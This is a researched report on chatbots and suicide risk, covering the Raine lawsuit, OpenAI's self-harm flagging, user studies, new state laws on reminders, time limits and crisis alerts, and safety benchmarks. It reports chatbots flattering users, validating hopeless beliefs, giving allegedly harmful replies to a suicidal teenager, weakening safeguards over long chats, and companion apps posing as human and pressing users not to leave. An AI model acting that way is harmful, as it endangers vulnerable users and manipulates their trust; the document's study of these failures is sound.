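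The Raines also allege that OpenAI weakened its instructions to the model. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. They say OpenAI told it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations and help users feel "heard and understood", without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, the company allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

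The timing is weak evidence that the second change harmed him, since he might have written more because he was getting worse. There is also a reasonable case for letting a chatbot discuss suicide, because someone who confides a suicidal thought and is flatly refused may not confide in anyone again. The alleged replies are much harder to defend, and no sensible reading of "take extra care" would permit them.

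In *Written Testimony*, Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told senators that the family had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and had no idea Adam was suicidal. About a week after Adam died, they got into his phone and looked for bullying or trouble on social media. They found the ChatGPT conversations "by chance".

OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment, writing in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the first court filings often leave out many of the circumstances in such cases. A complaint contains the exchanges that a family's lawyers chose to quote, so the full logs could change how some of those exchanges look. Matthew Raine himself testified that ChatGPT had displayed hotline information, although he called it "cursory" and said the harmful replies continued. By the time of OpenAI's update, a California court had combined several similar lawsuits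 into one proceeding.

### What the company could see

OpenAI had much more information than the parents. According to the complaint, its software scored every message for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of Adam's. It rated 181 of them as more likely than not to concern self-harm, and 23 as more than 90% likely. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory also recorded that he was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

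The scoring was far from perfect, since the last image he uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, but the trend was clear without relying on any single score. The lawyers also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. This comparison is less informative because replies urging him to call a suicide hotline would count too.

The family alleges that the flags never led OpenAI's systems to stop a conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that human reviewers examined threats to other people and might contact the police, but that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This is a serious concern, since people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they fear a police visit, but it doesn't explain why 377 flags on a 16-year-old's account should have no other consequence.

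Even with these records, a company may never learn that a user has died. It can tell only that the account is no longer used, which is common. A coroner knows about the death but has little reason to read the person's chats. The link between the two becomes public only if somebody unlocks the phone, finds that the chats haven't been deleted, recognises their importance and is willing to talk about them. If each of these four things happened half the time, independently of the others, only one case in 16 would become public. Investigators of infant deaths had a similar difficulty when nobody recorded which sleeper a baby had used.

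Families may also be unable to see all of a relative's messages. Garcia testified that Character Technologies had withheld Sewell's final messages from her, claiming they were confidential trade secrets, although her lawyers had read them. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), Matthew Raine said that companies should not be able to keep such deaths secret.

### How a chatbot might cause harm

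One proposed mechanism is excessive agreement. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found chatbots tend to mirror a user's mood and repeat the user's beliefs, even false ones. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement quoted in the Raines' complaint, that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, became "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company also described a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT could reinforce the idea by exploring it with interest. There is good evidence that models have behaved this way, but much less evidence of how often this changes what people do.

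Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. The complaint cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when each test was a single question, but 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

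Long use would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one in 100 messages about self-harm. Someone who sends ten such messages has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one dangerous reply. Someone who sends 377, the number flagged on Adam's account, has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁷⁷ ≈ 0.98).

The remaining mechanism is dependence. A lonely person may find the chatbot easier to talk to than other people, see less of them and become lonelier. Sewell's journal fits this pattern, but it also fits ordinary depression, which makes people withdraw too. Telling the two apart requires studies of many users.

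### More than a million people a week

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap.

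The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so the number would be at least 1.35 million if the share had stayed the same. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer percentage.

Many of these people may not have been suicidal. OpenAI warned that software that detects something rare has to tolerate false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and the software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users, the share OpenAI reported, but 40% of those flagged would be false alarms. Of 900 million users, it would correctly flag 810,000, wrongly flag 540,000 and miss 90,000.

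The weekly figures can't be added up over a year either. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.35 million people, if the same people appeared every week, to 70 million, if they were different each time.

Above all, the estimate describes what users wrote, not how ChatGPT affected them. Many would have been suicidal without it, and it may have helped some of them. Matthew Raine told the senators about another estimate, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then take their own lives. This is about what the background suicide rate would produce if the chatbot had no effect. More than 700,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, or about 14,000 a week. About a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, so about 1,400 of those who died each week would have been users, though not all would have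 discussed suicide with it.

Even a small effect on so many people could be very serious. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 14 deaths a week, or more than 700 a year. That is about ninety times the number caused by window-blind cords in the United States. National statistics would be unlikely to reveal this increase, or a 1% decrease that saved as many lives, because suicide rates change by more than 1% from year to year for other reasons.

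### What studies of users have found

Fang and colleagues, four of whom worked at OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people, whose average age was 40. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

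On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could have caused either result. After the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, people using voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those using text, though this advantage faded with heavier use. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than choosing topics freely. Loneliness differed between groups by only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

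The result most relevant to the lawsuits is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The participants chose how long to talk, though, so the comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but a breakup in the second week might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. A trial that limited some users' time at random would be more convincing.

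The study also included nobody who used ChatGPT as much as Adam allegedly did. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day on it and the heaviest user 28 minutes, compared with his alleged 222. And the study was much too small to measure suicide. Roughly one American in 7,000 dies by suicide each year, so about one death would be expected across a hundred four-week studies of this size.

A more recent study followed people more closely but provides weaker evidence about causes. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 102 people who already used companion apps. They talked to role-playing characters for a week on a platform that imitated Character.AI, then stopped for a week. Those with little depression, loneliness or social anxiety stayed fairly stable. More vulnerable users felt better while chatting, but their moods fluctuated more, and some had worse symptoms of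 depression after the week without chatting.

This could mean the chatbot hid a decline, or that losing a source of comfort made people feel worse. Some of the change may also have been the ordinary course of depression, which the researchers couldn't rule out because everyone followed the same schedule, with no comparison group. They also excluded people with serious mental health conditions, who may be at the greatest risk.

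### People who may benefit

Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and some evidence that chatbots can help prevent suicide. Vulnerable users in the study by Deng and colleagues felt real relief, even if it was brief. Someone in despair at 2 a.m. may have nobody to call, or be too ashamed to call. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct such users in the United States to 988, the suicide and crisis line, and a person who would never have looked up the number might call it.

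These benefits are even harder to count than the deaths. A grieving family may find a terrible conversation on a phone, but nobody looks for the conversations that helped someone feel better. Lawsuits and news reports will therefore include almost none of the people whom chatbots helped. Chatbots should not be judged from the court cases alone, though this does not excuse the replies that Adam allegedly received.

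### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and the company already faced dozens of private suits.

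The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI told the public it was safe. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Some of the demands go well beyond chatbot safety and would restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show the AI is aligned with human values.

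The states are relying on consumer-protection law, which suits this kind of hazard because a state can usually win by showing that a company misled its customers about a risk, without proving that the product caused a particular death. The approach has also worked against social media companies. The states sued OpenAI after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

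OpenAI answered that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and asked for industry-wide rules. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Because both came after Adam's death, they are a better argument against the states' request for new court orders than against the claim that OpenAI misled people earlier.

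## Break reminders, time limits and alerts for chatbot users

When eight states sued OpenAI, the company cited its break reminders as one of its safeguards. These are notices that suggest stopping during long use. The user doesn't have to respond, and nobody else is notified. Since 2025, New York, California, Washington and Oregon have passed laws requiring periodic notices to chatbot users, and California has also set default time limits for children. An alert to another person could do more, because a parent might learn of a crisis in time to help. But none of the four states requires an alert every time a user is in danger.

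### Notices every few hours

New York's rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). It requires companies that offer AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), this notice is required at the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The rule covers adults as well as children because "vulnerable people of all ages" use companion chatbots, according to a New York State Senate page on the law.

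Governor Kathy Hochul presented the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. But the notice doesn't have to include a suggestion to take a break, and the user can keep typing.

California's first chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It requires companies to notify users at least every three hours during continuing use that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. This requirement applies only to users the company knows are minors, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

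Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. Companies must also take reasonable measures so that chatbots don't discourage minors from taking breaks or act lonely or hurt when a minor tries to leave. This may matter more than the notice, because a reminder that a chatbot is artificial is unlikely to achieve much if the chatbot then pressures the user to stay.

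Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a break reminder for minors every three hours. The first version of the bill set the interval at one hour.

### California's time limits

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064. In a message quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he wrote that the state could not prepare young people for AI by keeping them from using it, and he promised to work on another bill. That bill became SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

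The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for users under 18:

- a limit of one hour on a single continuous session
- a limit of two hours a day on all the companion chatbots that one company controls
- no push notifications
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones

Only a parent can change these defaults, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account to the child's. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and over, who can return to a stored conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. A company can turn memory on by default for this group if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards. Adam was 16, so whether the law would have required memory to be off by default for him depends on how effective those controls were.

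These limits are stricter than a reminder because the child can't dismiss them. Suppose a 15-year-old chats in four 50-minute sessions each day, a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes. No session lasts three hours, so SB 243 never triggers a break reminder. Washington's hourly notice doesn't appear, though the child sees a notice at the start of each chat. Oregon's law counts "three hours of interaction" but doesn't specify that they must be continuous. If the day's chats count together, the child gets one reminder, half an hour into the last session. The one-hour session limit in Adam's Law has no effect, but the daily limit stops the child 20 minutes into the third session.

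The daily limit also has a gap, because it applies to each company separately. If the child has two of the sessions with one company's chatbot and two with another's, each company counts 100 minutes and neither has to step in. The session limit is even weaker, because the law doesn't define how long a pause ends a "continuous" session, so a company might let a child start again after a few minutes.

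*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that most of the new duties begin on 1 July. The section that deletes SB 243's rules for minors takes effect on 1 January, so for six months California law will apparently require neither the old break reminder nor the new time limits. TechNet, a trade association, had complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This may be why lawmakers removed the older rules. Companies may keep the reminders anyway, since they cost almost nothing to run.

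When the new duties begin, companies will again have to give children usage reminders and repeatedly tell them that they are talking to an AI. This time, the law lets each company set the intervals.

### Checking who is a child

Rules for children work only if a company can tell which users are children. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

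Apps mostly get a user's age range from the phone or computer. Another California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and pass on one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Eichen and Leong explain that a company that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. The signal will be wrong if someone entered the wrong age, and a child who borrows a parent's phone will look like an adult.

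Websites often get no such signal, in which case companies must follow a standard from California's 2024 social media law. The state attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would allow companies to estimate age from a face, check an identity document, or use a cryptographic method that reveals only whether someone is a minor. Companies could not rely on a user's stated age alone.

A company can avoid age checks by applying the protections for children to everyone, but then adults will also be cut off after two hours until the company actually knows that they are not children. Few companies are likely to accept that, so many adults will probably have to show a website their face or an identity document. This is a drawback for people who value being able to use chatbots anonymously.

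### New York's ban on companion features

On 28 October 2026 Hochul signed a second New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe" chatbot features for minors, but sets no time limit and requires no reminder or alert. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, encourage secrecy, or promote suicide or self-harm. Yanes (2026) reported in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

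Companies may not offer these features to anyone whose age they haven't checked. They can take a user's word only if the user says they are a minor. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the age data afterwards, as LaCasse noted in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

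The ban is closer to a built-in safeguard than any reminder is, and it also deals with the reason for long use. A lonely teenager has less reason to spend half the night with a chatbot that never poses as a friend.

Banning two of the features could cause trouble in a crisis, though. One is asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. If a teenager writes about wanting to die, asking whether they are safe is presumably a direct response, which the law allows. But if the same teenager returns the next day and asks for help with chemistry, a chatbot might break the law by first asking how they are feeling.

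The other is using information about a user's health or personal life that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session. Warning signs often build up over weeks, and a chatbot that can't use them may miss the meaning of a message like Sewell Setzer's "come home". California's law lets companies keep using information that is "necessary to ensure the child's safety", but New York's has no such exception. Companies might argue that a separate monitoring system is not a feature of the companion. The attorney general could settle the question before it reaches court by writing rules under the law.

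The Business Council of New York State raised a broader objection in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its comment on an earlier version of the bill. It argued that the definitions would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The final law exempts customer-service bots and research or technical tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general assistant that helps with homework would still have to avoid flattery and anything framed as a personal opinion. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

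Supporters answer that the features are the danger. The child-safety group Common Sense Media says in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that it backed the bill because the bill targets features that simulate companionship. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the Assembly, said lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Assembly passed it unanimously. Preventing deaths is a good reason to regulate companion features, but it does not answer Gluck's complaint about vague terms. A company that can't tell what counts as flattery may block minors, which Newsom wanted to avoid in California.

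### Who finds out about a crisis

All four states require companies to have a crisis protocol for users who mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In most cases, the response goes only to the user. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires the protocol to detect such messages and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Washington's requirement is similar. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, Oregon also requires the company to provide some "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice, but doesn't require it to contact anyone else.

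Adam's Law allows a company to respond to a child's risk of suicide or self-harm without telling a parent. If the company determines that a child poses a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a linked parent and tell the child that it is doing so, as long as notifying the parent would not put the child at risk of serious harm. Or it can give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline. Eichen and Leong read the law the same way.

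If a company knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. A parent whose child has died will usually know before the company does. But the company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help families who can't get their child's messages, as Sewell's mother says happened to her.

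The helpline option may be only a small improvement, since ChatGPT had already shown Adam hotline information, according to his father. A button that places the call is easier to use than a phone number, but a teenager who wants to hide a plan can ignore both.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules on human-like AI that would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user expressed an intention to die by suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

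OpenAI's parental controls already let a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and OpenAI may then notify the parent if its systems and human reviewers find signs of acute distress. This goes further than Adam's Law requires, but it protects only families who have set up the controls. The Raines thought ChatGPT was a study tool and might well have seen no need for the controls.

The table below applies the five parts of a check-in to these rules.

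| Rule | Who asks | How often | What counts as an answer | Who else finds out | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not human" notices (New York, Washington) | Nobody | At the start, then every three hours, or hourly for minors in Washington | None needed | Nobody | The chat continues |
| Break reminders for minors (SB 243, Oregon) | Nobody | Every three hours | None needed | Nobody | The chat continues |
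| Time limits (Adam's Law) | Nobody | After one hour, or two hours in a day | None accepted | Nobody | The chat stops |
| Banned features (New York, 2026) | Nobody | Never | None needed | Nobody | The features stay off |
| Crisis duty (Adam's Law) | Nobody, but the company must judge the danger | No interval set | None needed | A linked parent, if the company chooses | An alert or a helpline connection |
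| China's draft | A member of staff, after a suicidal message | As needed, with a reminder at two hours | Left to the staff member | A guardian or emergency contact | A person takes over |

None of the American rules requires a chatbot to ask the user a question and act on the answer. There is good reason not to copy the ship's alarm exactly, because a company that raised an alarm at every silence would raise millions a day. Silence on a ship's bridge at night is a sign of trouble, but people stop replying to chatbots all the time because they have finished their homework or gone to bed.

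A user's failure to reply is more concerning after a worrying message. If a user describes a plan to harm themselves and the chatbot asks whether they are safe right now, ten minutes without a reply could reasonably send the case to a human reviewer, who could then alert somebody. This would be a true check-in, and it would interrupt only the few users who had already given cause for concern.

### Whether reminders change anything

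The best evidence on reminders comes from older products. TikTok introduced a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for an hour in a day. The prompt cut average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, a drop of 1.4%, according to internal documents that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024. Teenagers could continue past the prompt, whereas only a parent can lift the limit under Adam's Law.

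In gambling, Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied 1.6 million online slot-machine sessions in which a message appeared to anyone who played 1,000 games in a row. A simple message led 0.67% of those who received it to stop. A longer one, which included a comparison with other players, led 1.39% to stop, but more than 98% still carried on. Chatbot users may respond differently from slot-machine players, but a three-hour reminder is also meant to reach heavy users.

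"Not human" notices have a different problem, which is that nearly everyone already knows they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed public policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Among those who saw no label, 98% knew that they had been talking to an AI, compared with 99% of those who saw one. People also paid little attention to labels, since 29.5% of those who had not seen one reported that they had. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence, which suggests that notices work better when they tell people something new.

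These participants were discussing policy, so they had little reason to forget what they were talking to. A person who has spent months with a romantic character may know it is software and still feel loved by it. It is unclear whether a notice helps such a person.

In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else would be reminded that they are alone. The Independent described this as adding distress to whatever brought the person to the chatbot. The researchers also warned that people may reveal more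 to something they know is not human, although what they tell it lacks the legal protection of a talk with a doctor or lawyer, WUWM (2026) reported.

The researchers infer this from what is known about lonely users, and have not yet shown that reminders cause harm. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want further research to find the best wording and to study how reminders affect emotional dependence, not to abolish reminders. Their argument is strongest against a fixed timer, which may go off just after a user has confided something painful. A reminder that suggested calling a friend would at least give the user something to do.

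Companies could settle much of this quickly. An operator with millions of users could randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders, then compare how long people kept chatting and how often they later expressed distress. Suicides would be too rare to compare, but a reminder that shortened sessions by only 1% would clearly be a weak safeguard.

### How well chatbots recognise a crisis

Crisis protocols and alerts both depend on noticing that somebody is in danger. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, using 960 simulated conversations. The researchers came from Singapore's media and technology regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They had one AI model play six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. Each conversation lasted 20 turns,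 and another model, GPT-5.4, scored the replies.

The companion apps, Replika and three characters on Character.AI, fully recognised the danger in 44% to 58% of conversations. They made crisis referrals in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots. The Character.AI characters did worse when the danger was greater. They fully recognised 62% to 88% of cases involving suicidal thoughts but 17% to 28% of those involving suicide plans. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised 98% of the cases involving suicidal thoughts and all of those involving plans.

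Part of the drop may come from the scoring. A chatbot could not get full marks if it missed a single message about a plan, even if it responded well to most of the conversation, and such messages appeared mostly in the planning conversations. This is a sensible way to score a safety test, but it means the two percentages measure slightly different things.

Chatbots that recognised a crisis also did not always respond safely. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, recognised the danger in 85% of conversations, but it behaved harmfully at least five times in 82.5% of its conversations, for example by validating hopeless beliefs. GPT-5.5 behaved harmfully at least five times in 16.7% of conversations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10%. Claude gave at least one harmful response in 46.7% of conversations.

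The exact figures call for caution. Real people in despair may write differently from a model pretending to be them. The outside experts reviewed the scoring definitions rather than the scores, and an OpenAI model was judging a newer OpenAI model. The test also measured only the chatbots' replies, so it can't show whether a company's hidden monitoring would have alerted anyone. But these problems don't easily explain a gap as large as that between 5.4% and 82.9%. The simulated users were Singaporean, so the test doesn't prove that the apps break American laws on crisis referrals, though it gives state regulators a good reason to check.

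Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions to simulated users who pushed them toward harmful behaviour, including manipulation and encouraging self-harm. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations turned unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn ones. The larger number of replies could explain this rise even if each reply became no more dangerous. If every reply carried an independent 9.8% risk, 51% of seven-turn conversations would turn unsafe (1 − 0.902⁷ ≈ 0.51), well above the actual figure.

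The differences between models were much larger. At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna was unsafe in 5.4% of conversations and the open-source model Qwen3-32B in 57.9%. Seven turns can take less than ten minutes, so a one-hour limit would come too late to prevent most of these failures. The choice of model probably matters more than the length of the session.

### False alarms and unsafe homes

An alert to a parent needs to be more accurate than a hotline message, which does a user little harm if it is shown by mistake. Suppose a million children have linked parents, and 100 of them are in immediate danger in a given week. If software detects 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other children, it will produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Some of the false alerts will concern children who were writing a story or worrying about a friend. Parents who receive a false alert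 may confront their child for no reason, or ignore the next alert.

Human review would help a lot. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismissed 10% of the real ones, parents would receive 81 correct alerts and 100 false ones. Reviewers would have to read about 1,090 cases a week, which a large company can easily afford. But strangers would be reading children's most private messages, and an alert delayed until Monday might come too late. The true error rates are unknown.

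Alerts may also make children less willing to talk. Adam's Law requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. This is fair to the child, but a teenager who wants to keep a secret can choose different words or a different chatbot. Therapists face the same problem. They generally keep what a teenager tells them private, except when there is immediate danger, and many teenagers still talk to them. The California standard of a "credible and imminent threat" resembles that exception and leaves ordinary unhappiness private.

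Alerting parents could leave some children worse off, such as a boy whose father beats him or a girl whose parents would throw her out for being gay. Under the law, companies must not send an alert if it risks serious harm to the child, but they can judge this only from what the child has written, and many children never mention danger at home. This risk is the best argument for allowing the helpline option.

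This is a weaker argument for letting companies show only a helpline every time. A helpline button is cheaper than human review and less likely to lead to a mistake that angers a family, so many companies will probably prefer it even when a linked parent could help. Lawmakers could have required both the helpline and the alert, except where the alert would endanger the child. According to the California State Assembly analysis, California's trade associations already considered the bill "overly prescriptive", and they would presumably have fought this requirement too. But companies that offer parental alerts voluntarily have shown that they can send them.

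### Adults

The time limits and parental alerts apply only to minors. In California, an adult gets a "not human" notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and is referred to a crisis service if the chatbot detects suicidal thoughts. But the worst result in the Singapore test involved an adult, the elderly widow. When she told a Character.AI character called Bully Cheerleader about a plan, the replies contained an average of 33 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation.

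A two-hour limit would be hard to justify for adults, many of whom use chatbots all day for work. Alerting a relative without the user's consent would be a serious intrusion, and fear of it might keep people from seeking help. A better option is to let adults name a trusted contact in advance, which OpenAI said in August 2025 it was exploring. The user then decides who should know, so an adult with a violent partner can choose a sister or a friend. But people have to set this up while they are well, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

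## What chatbot companies must disclose

The chatbot laws also require companies to disclose some information to users, some to the public and some to officials or auditors. The table lists the main duties in California and the European Union.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI (California) | Users who might otherwise think it human | January 2026 |
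| Warning about minors (California) | All users | January 2026 |
| Crisis protocol (California) | The public | January 2026 |
| Annual report on crisis referrals (California) | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public | 1 July 2027 |
| Child safety policy (California) | The public | 1 July 2027 |
| Risk assessment (California) | The company's own files and its auditor | 1 July 2027 |
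| Independent audit (California) | The attorney general and the public, in summary | 1 January 2029 |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI (EU) | Users | 2 August 2026 |
| Serious-incident reports on the largest models (EU) | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |

### What users see

Utah and Maine, like New York and California, require chatbots to identify themselves as AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, Utah requires a notice before the user reaches the chatbot's features and whenever the user asks. Maine requires a clear notice but doesn't specify how often it must appear.

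The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, also requires companies to tell every user that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". This warning is much vaguer than the danger label on a portable generator, because companies don't have to explain which minors are at risk or what could happen to them. Parents who think of ChatGPT as a study tool, as the Raines did, might not realise that a warning about "companion chatbots" applied to it.

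Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people, by their first interaction, that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, doubt that a single notice is enough for products designed for long and intimate use. In November 2025 they examined five of the most popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script in each app, first as a new user and later as a paying subscriber, and colleagues reviewed the recordings.

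The researchers counted 87 cases in which an app handled information in a way that benefited the company at the user's expense. The information was missing in 28 cases, unclear in 26, misleading in 18, delayed in 8 and false in 7. Many cases concerned prices or exaggerated abilities, such as "infinite" memory. The researchers also recorded 171 features or messages that made the characters seem human. Replika displayed a diary of what the character had supposedly done while the user was away, and Nomi replied "Wait, please don't go!" to a user who planned to leave.

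These totals depend on the reviewers' judgement and count trivial and serious cases equally. The researchers examined the apps before SB 243 took effect, so the study can't show whether the apps comply with it. But it does show that someone who reads once that a character is software may then see dozens of suggestions that it has feelings, which could weaken the notice's effect.

An AI notice could be more useful on Linky than on ChatGPT. Linky users receive messages from both people and AI characters and can't always tell which is which, while most people who open ChatGPT already know they're talking to an AI.

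All five apps' terms of service also implied that users were solely responsible for the chatbot's replies and for their own safety. Several let the company change the terms without telling users.

### Published protocols and policies

SB 243 requires companies to publish details of their crisis protocols. Adam's Law will also require any company that lets children use its chatbot to have a child safety policy (CalMatters, 2026). The policy must describe how the company prevents harm, identifies children and responds to a crisis. A company that excludes children must instead publish an explanation of how it checks users' ages.

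Few parents will read these pages, but outsiders can test the claims in them. In October 2026 a watchdog group found that some of the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and called the product an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). A specific promise that turns out to be false can also help a state show that a company misled its customers. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguely, which is easy to do because the law requires only a "high-level description".

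Adam's Law is stricter about the controls. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features.

### California's annual report

From 1 July 2027, companies must report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of California's public health department. The report has three fields:

- the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year
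- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols to stop the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

The first reports should therefore cover 2026, and the office must post the data online. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law doesn't define these methods. The report also has no field for the results of the measurement. It must contain "only" the listed information, so a company apparently can't add its number of users.

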